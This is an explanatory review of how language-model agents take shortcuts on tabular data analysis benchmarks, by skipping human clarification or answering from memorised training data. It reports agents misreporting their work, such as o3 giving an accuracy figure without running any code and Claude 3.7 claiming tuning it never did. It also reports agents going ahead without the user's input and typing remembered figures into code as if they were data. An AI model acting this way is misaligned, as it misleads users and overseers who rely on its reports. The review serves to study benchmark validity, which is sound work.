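# Shortcuts by language models in tabular data analysis benchmarks: skipped human input and remembered answers

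## What the benchmarks ask and what counts as a shortcut

Tabular data analysis means answering questions from data in rows and columns, such as a sales ledger or the patient records of a clinical trial. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to measure how well language models do this. The models usually work as agents, which means they write code or call tools and read the results in a loop until they submit an answer. Most benchmarks score only that final answer, so an agent can get it right without doing the work. It may go ahead without a decision or fact that it should have obtained from a person, or it may answer from what the model learned in training when the task was to answer from the files.

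### One task from start to finish

*InfiAgent-DABench* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark of this kind, includes a question about a list of passengers. The agent must delete every passenger whose cabin is missing, fill in missing ages with the median age, and report the number of remaining rows and the median it used.

The agent receives the question as text, along with a required answer format, a description of the data and the location of a CSV file, which is a table stored as plain text. The answer should come from the data supplied in this file. The agent also has a sandbox, an isolated environment where its code can run without affecting anything else. *DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts this question and many others into a common set-up, in which the sandbox keeps variables in memory between steps and the agent can read the data files but cannot change them.

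In a sound run, the agent loads the file and prints the first rows, which the sandbox returns as text. The agent then drops the rows with no cabin listed and counts the 204 that remain. It computes the median age of those passengers, 36.0, and submits both figures. A program compares them with the answer key, the task's fixed reference answer, and marks the run correct. The full record of the agent's steps, code, outputs and messages is called the run's trajectory.

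The passenger question is closed, meaning it has one right answer, which a program can match exactly. Multiple-choice questions are also closed, but they are easier to guess correctly. Numerical questions usually allow some tolerance. *Are LLMs Capable of Data-based Statistical and Causal Reasoning?* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) accepts any number within 3% of the correct answer. Benchmarks produce their answer keys in different ways. *SleuthBench* (2026) plants known statistical patterns in public tables and computes the answers by a fixed procedure, but lets the agent choose its own method.

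In a prediction task, the agent gets a training table that contains the outcomes and a test table that lacks them. It fits a model and submits a file of predictions. There is no single answer to match, so a program scores the predictions by a measure such as the share of correct labels. Multi-round tasks spread the work over a conversation. In *IDA-Bench*, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), a second language model, called a simulated user, plays an analyst who gives the agent instructions step by step.

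### How the data reach the answer

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, write the loop down in a form that shows where the data come in. Let x be the task and E the data. At step i the agent issues uᵢ, a piece of code or a tool call, and receives an observation oᵢ, which is whatever comes back when uᵢ runs on the data:

oᵢ = Exec(uᵢ, E)

After n steps the trajectory is τ = (u₁, o₁, …, uₙ, oₙ), and the agent gives its final answer a:

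a = π_θ(x, τ)

Here π_θ is the agent and θ is the model's weights, which training has fixed. E does not appear in the second equation, so the data can influence the answer only through the observations. What the model retains from training is stored in θ and is usually called parametric knowledge. It includes Python syntax, the meaning of a median, and the results of famous trials.

However, the observation Exec(uᵢ, E) can be the same whatever E contains, and Nie and colleagues describe a run in which this happened. They asked an agent which group in a migraine trial had more patients who were pain free 24 hours after acupuncture, but withheld the data file. The agent searched the directory, found no data, and typed figures from memory into its code (10 of 43 patients in the treatment group and 2 of 46 in the control group). The sandbox printed 23.26% and 4.35%, and the agent correctly answered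 that it was the treatment group. The trajectory contains code, output and a comparison of percentages, all based on remembered numbers.

Nie and colleagues attribute this run to contamination, the presence of benchmark questions, datasets or answers in a model's training data. Public tables are especially prone to this. The figures in the passenger question match the public Titanic list, and *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had essentially memorised that dataset and several other popular ones. A model's failure to recite a table is only weak evidence that it hasn't seen the data. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) applied the same recitation tests to other models, which reconstructed almost nothing of the Titanic data, but a finer-grained test indicated that they had some knowledge of it.

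Besides contamination, parametric knowledge includes general knowledge that lets a model infer an answer from a variable's name. Another agent in Nie and colleagues' study, again without the file, correctly inferred from the name "smoke" whether a variable was numerical or categorical. The two can also work together. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) cites findings that contamination effects emerge in datasets with meaningful column names or interpretable categories.

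Outcome scoring only compares the final answer a with the key. Process scoring also evaluates the trajectory τ, often using an LLM judge, a language model that grades an answer or a trajectory. Zhang and Li gave their judge the question, the key, a shortened trajectory and the final answer. In the acupuncture run, such a judge would have to notice that the patient numbers came from the agent's own code, not from a file.

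### The two shortcuts

A shortcut is a way to get credit for an answer without doing work the task was meant to require. One kind skips human input, meaning the instructions, decisions or facts that the agent is supposed to get from a person before continuing.

The passenger question shows how the need for human input arises. It is worded as a request for "the median age of all passengers", and one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, took the median of the full list, 28.0, before deleting any rows. Nie and colleagues count this as a failure to follow instructions, since the answer key is based on deleting rows first. But the wording supports the model's reading about as well, and an analyst who could easily ask a colleague would probably have done so.

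*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for tasks in which the agent must build a predictive model. It defines a framing as a definite version of the problem, which specifies the column to predict and the measure of success. If only one framing fits the prompt and data, the agent should proceed. It should ask if several fit and the choice between them would change what a competent analyst does.

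One of Stoisser and colleagues' tasks originally told the agent to predict the "count" column in a table on bike-sharing demand. They renamed that column val_1, added a plausible decoy called val_2, and changed the prompt to "predict value", so the agent can't tell from the prompt or the files which column the user wants. If it picks val_2 without asking, it commits what they call an unflagged misframing and will usually score badly. Picking val_1 without asking skips the same question but doesn't lower the score. In multi-round tasks, the missing input can be just an instruction that the simulated user has not given yet.

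In the other shortcut, the model answers from knowledge it learned in training instead of from the supplied data. An invented table of one kiosk's sales, counted in portions, shows why a correct answer may not reveal this.

| Product | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Hot soup | 720 | 260 |
| Ice cream | 940 | 310 |

An agent's answer can show whether it used the table only if the table's answer differs from what the agent would assume without it. Suppose a benchmark asks whether a kiosk sold more soup in January or July, and the table shows January. An agent that reads the table gets full credit, but so does an agent that never opens the file and assumes people want soup in winter. Now suppose the question is about ice cream, and the table again shows January, perhaps because the kiosk stands beside a skating rink that closes in summer. The agent that reads the table answers January, while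 the agent that relies on common belief answers July. Even then, a single answer is weak evidence, since an agent that opened the file might misread a column heading and answer July, and one that didn't might guess January.

Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, apply the idea on a larger scale. They replaced facts in a football database, such as countries' capitals and players' citizenship, with false but consistent ones, and asked models 214 matched questions in both versions. The answer key always matches the table supplied. GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on the two versions when the answer needed only one row of one table. When it had to combine several tables and reason about dates or comparisons, its accuracy was 18.92 points lower on the altered version. Interference from familiar facts is the likely explanation, because the question template and the reasoning path are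 the same in both versions. The models read excerpts of the tables in the prompt and wrote no code, so the result does not transfer directly to agents.

### Mistakes, inability and ordinary background knowledge

A model can give a wrong answer without taking a shortcut. In one run that Nie and colleagues examined, GPT-5.1 had to compare gene expression between two types of cell. It used the data, but it grouped the cells by columns of subtype labels, overlooked the column that held the cell types, and named the wrong gene.

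An agent may also be unable to finish. In another run, the same model had to find which of 2,000 genes varied most distinctively between donors. Its computation exceeded the time limit, so it guessed, returning the first gene on its list. If that gene had matched the answer key, the run would have earned credit for an unfinished analysis. This is also an omission, but the agent neither relied on a remembered answer nor failed to consult a person.

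Using background knowledge is not a fault either. Analysts need it to choose a method and to recognise that a patient's age of 340 is an entry error. An agent that finds the kiosk's January ice cream sales odd and checks whether someone has swapped the columns is doing good work. Background knowledge can also cause errors even when the agent does use the data. Claude Sonnet 4 was asked which numerical column in a table of countries correlated most strongly with a happiness score. It excluded the happiness rank because the rank derives from the score, and answered GDP per capita. Many analysts would do the same, but the question covered all other numerical columns, and the expected answer was the rank.

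A definition of a shortcut therefore has to separate acceptable uses of knowledge from unacceptable ones. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) do this in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* for problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They call a correct solution a hack if, at an essential step, a strategy that experts would not accept replaces the ability that the problem targets. A solution is not a hack just because it guesses an incidental value or uses a different method from the reference solution. The same technique can therefore be acceptable in one problem and a hack in another. Citing an established theorem and applying it correctly is acceptable, but asserting a formula from memory is a hack if the task was to derive it.

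The distinction between recalling a method and recalling an answer applies fairly directly to tables. An agent may recall how to compute a confidence interval, but if it recalls the interval itself, it has skipped the task. Causal questions are harder to classify. For example, knowing that smoking harms the lungs may be a good reason to include a variable in a statistical model, but it may also be the answer to the question.

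Calling something a shortcut doesn't require a judgment about the agent's intent. Zhang and Li call an answer grounded if it stays the same under irrelevant edits to the data and responds when the evidence changes, and they set no condition on the reasoning behind it. Under that definition, an agent can use prior knowledge to expect July, as long as it answers January when the table shows January. A shortcut also doesn't have to be concealed. In the acupuncture run, the agent wrote in a code comment that the trial was a well-known case study.

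The distinction matters because people take the scores as evidence that an agent can derive conclusions from the data it is given, including new data. Zhang and Li use the term construct validity for whether a score supports the claim that people use it to make. A hospital's admissions from last month are in no model's training data, and only its staff may know the rule they use to count transfers between wards. An agent that scores well on a benchmark by remembering published tables, or by choosing silently between two readings of a request, can still be of little use there.

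## Whether agents wait for human input, ask for it and use it

Suppose the owner of the kiosk wants to know its July revenue from ice cream. The table lists the number of portions sold, but only the owner knows the price. An agent can mishandle this in three ways. It may assume a price without asking. It may ask but go ahead before the owner replies, or keep its own price after the owner has named a different one. Or it may falsely claim, for example, that it used the owner's price or that the owner confirmed a price nobody had mentioned.

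Each of these faults requires a different check. Counting the agent's questions shows whether it asked. Comparing the human's reply with the code shows whether the agent used the reply, and comparing the agent's summary with the rest of the trajectory can reveal a false report. If the agent assumes a wrong price, it finishes without an error message, but its output is incorrect. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a silent failure. The survey lists missing clarification among four open reliability problems of data agents.

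### Guidance that arrives over several rounds

Li and colleagues built IDA-Bench in May 2025 to test whether agents can follow an analyst's guidance through a long conversation. They began with 15,108 recent notebooks from Kaggle, a website where people share datasets and analyses. A notebook is a document that combines code with its results. Automatic filters and a manual review left 25, each written to predict something such as whether it will rain tomorrow in Australia or how long people will listen to a podcast.

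A language model extracted the decisions behind each notebook and wrote them up as 209 short insights, between 6 and 10 per task. One insight is to fill in missing spending figures with zeros, on the assumption that those passengers spent nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays a simulated user who has access to the insights, while the agent does not. The simulated user is instructed to begin with general requests and give details only when the agent asks for guidance or contradicts an insight. An agent that goes ahead without asking may therefore never receive some of the insights.

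The agent's instructions tell it to start by asking the user about the data and the problem. Before making any consequential change to the dataset, it must describe the change and get the user's explicit approval. The conversation can last up to 30 rounds. A program then scores the agent's predictions, and the run succeeds if they are at least as good as those of the original notebook, the human baseline.

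| Agent | Average turns with the user | Average code snippets | Valid submissions | Matched the human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.24 | 11.80 | 88% | 40% |
| OpenAI o3 | 9.72 | 1.08 | 12% | 4% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 9.16 | 7.04 | 96% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.08 | 12.32 | 96% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.24 | 12.16 | 68% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.32 | 8.96 | 100% | 40% |

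Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each succeeded on 10 of the 25 tasks, although Gemini exchanged more than three times as many turns with the user. Claude averaged 5.32 turns, which is fewer than the number of insights in any task. The user can put several insights into one message, so this average alone doesn't prove that Claude missed any. But Li and colleagues observed that Claude often continued without waiting for instructions and missed insights as a result, even though it matched Gemini's success rate.

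Another experiment suggests that the guidance does help, at least for DeepSeek-V3. It used a different simulated user, which held more precise instructions and gave them out bit by bit until none were left. DeepSeek-V3's success rate rose from 24% to about 40%, even though the model produced fewer valid submissions. An agent that misses the guidance can still pass if it is good at building models, since the baseline is only what one notebook's author achieved. Agents can also fail for unrelated reasons, even after collecting all of the guidance. Gemini made no valid submission on three tasks, and it sometimes failed because it ran out of rounds.

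A finer measure does show a difference between Gemini and Claude. For each valid submission, Li and colleagues calculated how far it fell short of the baseline, as a fraction of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score. Gemini fell short by 0.045 on average and Claude by 0.207. The difference may be due to missed guidance or to weaker modelling. To find out which, one would have to count how many insights the user passed on in each run and how many of them the agent's code implemented.

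The success rates are also imprecise. With 25 tasks, an observed rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate between about 23% and 59%. When DeepSeek-V3 repeated the tasks, it succeeded on 25% of them in a single attempt but on only 5% in all three attempts, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that some successes were lucky guesses.

All six models date from the first half of 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. No results for current models appear to be public. IDA-Bench is therefore better evidence of what a final score can miss than of how today's agents behave.

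### Going ahead anyway, and reporting work that did not happen

In one trajectory, Claude 3.7 had to identify the author of a passage of text. The simulated user recommended singular value decomposition (SVD), a method that compresses thousands of word counts into a small number of columns. The user reported success with applying SVD separately to word and character features and then combining the results. Claude 3.7 called this an excellent suggestion and tried it with 300 columns, while the original notebook had used 20. It got an accuracy of 76.8%, went back to its earlier model, and told the user that SVD was not effective for this task.

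Li and colleagues describe this as dismissing the user's advice. That is a little harsh, because Claude did try SVD, and the poor result gave it some reason to drop the method. However, the user had reported good results with SVD, so the obvious next step was to ask what settings the user had chosen, and Claude did not ask. DeepSeek-R1 more plainly went ahead without guidance. Asked to predict the range of electric cars, it submitted the median range in the training data for every car in the first round, and it kept predicting medians for the rest of the conversation.

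False reports range from small exaggerations to entirely invented results. After the user recommended XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, Claude 3.7 picked a single group of settings without comparing it with any others, then reported that it had used "optimized hyperparameters". OpenAI's o3 wrote no code in its entire run, yet when the user asked it to evaluate a model that predicts rain, it reported an accuracy of 0.87 and a full breakdown of correct and incorrect predictions.

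The simulated user receives only the agent's summaries, so it could not detect any of this, and neither could a manager who reads only the summary. The scoring program does detect an agent like o3 in most cases, because an agent that runs no code usually leaves no file of predictions to score. It can't detect exaggerated claims about tuning, because it checks only the predictions, which the agent still produces.

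Gemini 2.5 Pro had the opposite fault. In a task on store sales, it proposed a plan for dividing the data and asked the user to confirm, which the user did. Gemini then restated much the same plan and asked again, and kept doing this until the rounds ran out. This partly followed its instructions, but they required approval only for consequential changes to the dataset, and the user had already approved this one. Claude 3.7, working under the same instructions, asked for confirmation too little.

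### Facts that the agent can get only by asking

An agent can pass an IDA-Bench task without learning what the user knows. Other researchers have designed tasks in which that is nearly impossible, so that failing to ask lowers the agent's score.

Tapilot-Crossing, a 2024 benchmark, was an early step in this direction. According to the survey *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), language models played the staff of a company who solve a client's problem with a chatbot's help. People then selected the exchanges in which the chatbot's code was correct, which produced 1,024 test interactions. Some specify every detail, while others require the agent to take a particular action, such as asking a follow-up question, which a simulated user answers. These clarification tasks test whether an agent can ask a useful question when the task requires one, but not whether it would notice the need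 on its own. The material is also narrow, since all of it comes from five Kaggle tables, as Li and colleagues point out. *ConDABench* (2025), a later benchmark for conversational data analysis, similarly criticizes Tapilot-Crossing's fixed set of scenarios.

Most of the later work concerns databases. The agent receives a question in ordinary language and writes a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from tables. Many older multi-turn datasets contain recorded conversations, so every model gets the same clarifications whether or not it would have asked for them. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the recordings with a simulated user who replies to whatever the agent asks.

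The annotators made clear questions ambiguous by using vague terms such as "elderly people" or by deleting entries from the reference material that defines the database's technical terms. The full set has 600 tasks, with an average of almost four ambiguities each. The annotators also checked that each task could be solved with the clarifications but not without them.

Huo and colleagues tested seven models in two settings. In the conversational setting, the model can ask up to three questions more than the number of ambiguities before it writes its query. In the agentic setting, the model decides when to ask questions, explore the database and submit. Every action uses up part of a budget of 12 units plus two for each ambiguity, and asking the user is one of the two actions that use the most units.

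GPT-5 did worst of the seven models in the conversational setting, where it answered 14.5% of the opening questions correctly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 25%. In the agentic setting, GPT-5 did best, with 29.2%. To find out why it did so badly in conversation, Huo and colleagues gave GPT-5 the clarifications that two more successful models had obtained and let it write the query from those. Its success rate rose significantly, so GPT-5 could evidently write the queries but had not obtained the necessary facts from the user.

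In the agentic setting, the models did ask the user questions, but they neglected to read the documentation and the database's structure. Asking the user and submitting a query together made up about 61% of all actions. Reading would have taken fewer resources and might have shown the models what to ask. All seven models are from 2025 or earlier, and better ones have since appeared.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) measures the questions that agents ask. Half of its 300 tasks involve databases and the other half software. Each task has three to five gaps that the agent cannot fill by exploring or guessing. In one task, the agent must count "quick pit stops" in motor races, but nothing defines how short a quick stop is. In another, a table has seven similar rating columns, and the request doesn't specify which one is the overall rating. Some tasks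 contain contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern Californian schools that names schools in the south.

The agent can call a tool named ask_human. A language model behind the tool compares the agent's question with the list of gaps and returns the stored answer for the matching gap, or "irrelevant question" if none matches. A task qualified for the benchmark only if the reference models failed it at least 95% of the time when they could not ask, and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time when it had all the answers from the start.

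Two figures describe the agent's questions. Recall is the share of the gaps that it resolved by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that addressed a gap. Trinh and colleagues combine the two in a score called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps has a recall of 80%. If only four of those questions were relevant, its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

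On the database tasks, the results were as follows. A model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Passed with all facts supplied | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

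The two GPT models seldom asked about missing information, although more than half of the questions they did ask were relevant. Claude and Gemini resolved about three in five gaps, but that wasn't enough for most tasks, because a single unresolved gap makes the answer wrong. Misuse of the replies probably explains only a small part of the failures, since every model passed at least 86% of the tasks when given all the facts at the start. It may explain somewhat more than this suggests, because an agent can more easily lose track of a reply that arrives midway through a long run.

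An agent may not ask for input because it hasn't noticed the gap, or because it has noticed and carries on anyway. Noticing depends on looking at the data. When Trinh and colleagues removed Claude's database access, leaving only the task description and the ask_human tool, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. They also had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed runs by cause. The GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs, with no sign of doubt. Claude often wrote explicitly in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. It did this in 45% of the Claude failures that the sorting model classed under "alignment", one of three categories.

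Training can improve the questions agents ask. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, on 120 tasks by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. Each question that addressed a gap added 0.3 points to the reward, and each irrelevant or repeated one subtracted 0.1. At the end of a run, the model received a further reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. Its recall, precision and success rate all rose on new tasks. A version trained only on database tasks also asked better questions in software tasks, and vice versa. This suggests that ordinary training, which often rewards only the final answer, is part of the problem.

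### How often recent models ask

The most recent figures come from agents that use a web browser, so they are only indirect evidence about table analysis. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a language model played 44 people, including retired people on low incomes and experts in their field. It rewrote each of 74 tasks in the words of four of these people, sometimes leaving out requirements, and then answered the agent's questions in character. In about half of the tasks, the agent had to find information, and in the rest it had to take an action, such as booking a stay or sending an offer to a freelancer.

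The simulated users left out requirements mainly in the information tasks, yet most agents hardly ever asked questions in those tasks. GPT-6 Astra asked at least one question in 23.0% of these runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. The other seven models each asked in at most 5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash never asked. These rates include runs in which the user had left nothing out and the agent was right not to ask. Agents asked more often before taking an action. GPT-6 Astra asked in 53.5% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 49.3%.

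Of the 609 questions that the nine models asked, only 24% targeted a requirement that the user had omitted. Another 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and the remaining 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. Even when agents asked about an omitted requirement, they often failed to satisfy it. In information tasks, they satisfied the requirement in only 10 of the 33 cases where they asked about it, or 30%. They satisfied the same requirements 61% of the time when the request contained the original wording.

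However, a lack of questions does not explain most failures. Li, Cao and colleagues examined the runs that scored lower than the same model did with the original wording. In 59.9% of them, the agent acted on what the user told it but still got something wrong. Only 17.1% lost points solely because of requirements the user never mentioned.

In their data, the agent's final message also did not match what had happened in 45% of the lower-scoring runs on information tasks and 26% of those on action tasks. The rates were lower for GPT-6 Astra (12% and 14%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (24% and 6%). These figures rely on a language model's labels and count any misstatement about the outcome, not just claims about following the user's directions. Excluding runs in which the agent had stopped at the user's request, simulated users gave failed action runs an average rating of 3.47 out of 5 when the final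 message was misleading and 3.13 when it was accurate.

### Unreliable replies and the cost of asking

All of these studies depend on simulated users, who can be wrong. In PersonaCUABench, 78% of the replies to agents' questions added details that were not in the task, and 9% contradicted the task. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, so all four runs failed. When given the task's original wording, the agent passed without asking any questions.

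Li, Cao and colleagues then ran GPT-6 Astra again and required it to ask at least one question before it acted. The share of reworded tasks in which it asked a question rose from 38% to 100%, but its average completion score fell from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference small enough to be chance. In the action tasks with the original wording, where no information was missing, it passed 17 tasks instead of 21. The simulated user invented new conditions in its replies, and the agent followed them. A real user might not invent conditions, so the experiment is weak evidence against asking. It does show that requiring an agent to ask a question is a poor substitute for the agent recognising what it needs to know.

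A simulated user can also answer questions it should refuse, such as a request for the correct query. Huo and colleagues wrote 2,100 test questions that included some of this kind, and ordinary simulated users failed on up to 67.4% of those. These failures make asking look more useful than it would be in practice. Splitting the simulated user's job into two steps reduced the failure rate to as little as 2.7%. A language model first classifies the agent's question as one about a known ambiguity, one about some other reasonable detail, or one to refuse. It then writes a reply that fits the class.

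In IDA-Bench, the user's advice sometimes conflicted with the notebook it was supposed to represent. Li and colleagues had another language model compare the user's messages with the detailed steps in the notebook. In five cases the user had proposed a different kind of model from the notebook's, and in others it had suggested dropping columns that the notebook needed. An agent would sometimes have been right to ignore such advice, at least by the standard of the baseline. HiL-Bench avoids this problem because its human tool returns only stored answers, but this also makes the tool less realistic. A colleague will usually try to work out what a vague question means, whereas the tool labels it irrelevant.

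To test how closely simulated users resemble people, Huo and colleagues asked human experts to take the user's place for 100 tasks with each of the seven models. Models that succeeded with humans also tended to succeed with the improved simulated user, with a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary one. But a correlation across seven models is imprecise, and this one covers only success rates, so the people may have said quite different things from the simulated users. Li, Cao and colleagues cite a study in which 451 people replaced the simulated users of another benchmark. The simulated users were wordier and more polite than the people, and their first requests were more complete. If that holds for data analysis too, real requests have more gaps than those in the benchmarks, and agents need to ask more often.

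The choice of model to simulate the user may also matter. *DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make charts, uses nine language models as simulated users. It compares them by how often they led agents to ask questions and how much their replies improved the results, and pools the nine so that no single style of interaction determines the outcome.

Asking also takes up other people's time. A kiosk owner who has to answer fifty questions about one revenue figure might as well calculate it herself. Trinh and colleagues therefore include precision in their score, and Huo and colleagues penalize each question. How heavily to count unnecessary questions is a matter of choice, though. Ask-F1 weights precision and recall equally, which may suit a routine sales report. In a clinical trial, one wrong assumption about which patients to exclude can change the conclusion, so a few unnecessary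 questions are a minor drawback.

Not every request needs clarification, and the rule of Stoisser and colleagues allows for this. HiL-Bench can penalise irrelevant questions, but because every task contains gaps, it cannot show whether an agent would avoid asking questions when a request is complete. A fair test would have to mix complete and incomplete requests without indicating which are which.

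A scoring program can penalize an agent for waiting for approval. Some of the simulated users in PersonaCUABench asked to see a draft or review a decision before the agent continued. In one case, the user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent an offer to a freelancer. The agent prepared the offer, left it unsent and reported this truthfully, but the program marked the task as failed because no offer had been sent. Stops that the user had requested account for 11.2% of the runs that lost points. Training an agent on that score would teach it to skip the approval.

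### Instructions to consult a person and built-in approval

In most of these tests, the agent may ask questions but does not have to. No study of table analysis appears to have measured how often agents obey an explicit instruction to consult a person before they continue. IDA-Bench comes close, because its instructions require the agent to question the user at the start and get approval before important changes, but its success rate does not depend on whether the agent complied. PersonaCUABench offers a rough indication from web browsing. When users asked to review an action first, agents asked them a question in 78% of runs, compared with 16% when users told them to act. The 78% is not a compliance rate, because an agent can also respect such a request by ending its run with a draft.

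The alternative is to design the workflow so that it cannot start without a person. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Netflix, oci-agent. It estimates causal effects, such as the effect of playing a game on whether members keep their subscription, from records of what members did rather than from an experiment. A data scientist first writes the analysis plan, which names the presumed cause, the outcome and the other factors to adjust for. The agent carries out the plan in a prepared notebook made of tested statistical tools. A critic agent then reviews the results and points out weaknesses. Finally, the data scientist examines the critic's report and the notebook, which they can rerun.

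A case from Chou and colleagues shows why the last step should cover more than a summary. They wanted to know how a new type of entertainment affected subscriptions. They gave the plan to Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its own, and it chose a defensible method and returned a polished report. Within oci-agent, the same model produced an estimate only a quarter as large. The critic flagged that a simple comparison was misleading because early users of the new entertainment differed so much from other members. In a test on 231 artificial datasets with known answers, the critic rejected 39 of the estimates, and those were less accurate than the ones it accepted.

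These comparisons change only the tools and keep the human's plan the same, so they measure what the prepared notebook and the critic contribute, but not what the human contributes. The agent cannot skip the plan, because the workflow has nothing to run without one. The final review is less certain to happen, because Netflix uses oci-agent for more than 100 analyses a month and a busy data scientist can approve a notebook without reading it.

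## What models answer when the data files are withheld

Researchers can test whether an agent needs the data files by withholding them and asking the same questions. The agent's accuracy without the files is the no-data baseline. If it is high, the benchmark gives credit for answers that require no data analysis.

### How to read a no-data score

A researcher first runs the agent with the question and the data files, and scores its answers against the key. The researcher then repeats the run with the same model, wording and answer key, but with an empty data folder. Finally, the researcher compares both scores with chance, the accuracy of random guessing.

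The comparison with chance matters most in multiple-choice tests. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions about kiosks, each asking which of four products sold best in a certain month. An agent answers 70 correctly with the sales tables and 40 without them. Its score without the tables is 57% of its score with them, but some of the 40 correct answers are probably lucky guesses, because picking at random would get about 25 right.

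To remove the lucky guesses, assume that the agent knows or can work out the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest at random. If g is the chance of guessing correctly, its accuracy a is

a = k + (1 − k)g

which gives

k = (a − g) / (1 − g)

With g = 0.25, k is 0.20 without the tables and 0.60 with them. The agent can therefore answer about 20 questions without the tables and 60 with them, without relying on guesses. That is a third as many, well below the apparent 57%. An agent with no relevant knowledge would still get 25 right by guessing, which is 36% of the normal score of 70.

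The correction is approximate, because an agent that can rule out two of the four products guesses correctly half the time. Numerical questions need hardly any correction, since a random number is almost never right.

A no-data score can also be too low. An agent that finds an empty folder may reply that it cannot answer without data. That is the best reply, but it counts as an error because it doesn't match the answer key. A careful agent can therefore score lower than a reckless one, even if it knows just as much. To measure what a model knows, the researcher has to ask for a best guess and count refusals separately.

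### How much accuracy remains

In January 2026, Nie and colleagues published a comparison of this kind for three benchmarks as part of DSGym. The first, QRData, is a set of statistical and causal questions by Liu, Wu and colleagues. The second, DAEval, is the question set of InfiAgent-DABench and includes the passenger question. In the third, DiscoveryBench, the agent receives data and a research goal and has to state a finding, such as how urban land use affected the spread of introduced plants in Catalonia.

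Without the files, accuracy fell by an average of 40.5% on QRData, 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and 86.8% on DAEval. These drops are most likely relative to normal accuracy. Strong models with the files correctly answer about 90% of a corrected version of DAEval, so a fall of 86.8 percentage points would leave them with almost nothing, yet Nie and colleagues describe the remaining accuracy on all three benchmarks as substantial. If the drops are relative, an agent that normally gets 90 of 100 DAEval questions right still gets about 12 right without the files. On QRData, where 60 of 100 is a typical score, it still gets about 36 right.

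Some of those 36 must be lucky guesses, and Nie and colleagues do not mention correcting for them. QRData includes many multiple-choice questions, some with only two or three options, whereas DAEval often asks for exact figures. If, for example, two thirds of the QRData questions had three options each, random guessing would answer about 22 of every 100 QRData questions correctly. Question format could therefore explain much of the difference between the two benchmarks. DiscoveryBench has no fixed guessing rate, but a plausible general statement about land use and plants may be close enough to the expected finding to earn credit.

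In a blog post about the work, Nie and colleagues attribute the answers to information the models memorised in training. In their paper, they are more cautious and also mention strong prior beliefs and pattern matching. The caution is justified because the baseline shows that a model can answer without the files, but not how it does so.

### Two trajectories without data

The trajectories help show how the models answer without the files. The question about the variable "smoke" normally comes with a file called smoking.csv. When the file was withheld, the agent ran no code and did not try to open anything. It reasoned that a variable with this name usually records whether someone smokes, or sorts people into a few groups by how often they smoke, and concluded that the variable was categorical.

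Nie and colleagues call this a domain-prior shortcut. The inference is sensible but could easily have been wrong. In another table, a column called "smoke" might hold the number of cigarettes per day, which is numerical. An analyst would check the column, and the question was presumably meant to test that step.

The acupuncture run described earlier took more steps. The agent identified the question as a standard example from an introductory statistics textbook before it typed the remembered patient counts into its code. It also searched every subfolder for CSV, text, Excel and JSON files but found only code files.

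A program that searches trajectories for runs that never read a data file would catch both of these agents, but it would miss an agent that opens the file, prints a few rows and then uses remembered numbers.

The counts are the best evidence that the acupuncture agent relied on contamination. The agent could have guessed that the treatment group did better, since textbooks tend to use trials that found an effect, but it could not have inferred from the wording of the question that exactly 10 of 43 treated patients became pain free.

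The acupuncture agent looked for the data before relying on memory, so it would probably have loaded the file if it had been available. The other agent never looked, and might well have skipped the file even when it was provided.

### Removing the questions that models can answer anyway

Nie and colleagues used the no-data test to clean up QRData and DAEval. They reviewed every question by hand and removed faulty ones, such as a causal question whose options A and B were identical. They then gave the remaining questions to five frontier models without the data files and dropped every question that at least three models answered correctly.

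The size of the final suite indicates how many questions Nie and colleagues removed. It has 972 analysis tasks, including 90 new ones from biology and all of DABStep, a set of financial questions. DABStep has 450 tasks, according to *DS-STAR* (2025), a paper about a data science agent. That leaves 432 tasks from QRData and DAEval, and most of the published accuracy figures fit a split of 251 from QRData and 181 from DAEval. QRData originally had 411 questions and DAEval had 257, so they removed about 39% of QRData and 30% of DAEval.

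Those shares include the faulty questions, so the no-data filter alone removed fewer. The models could answer few DAEval questions without data, so most of the questions removed from it were probably faulty.

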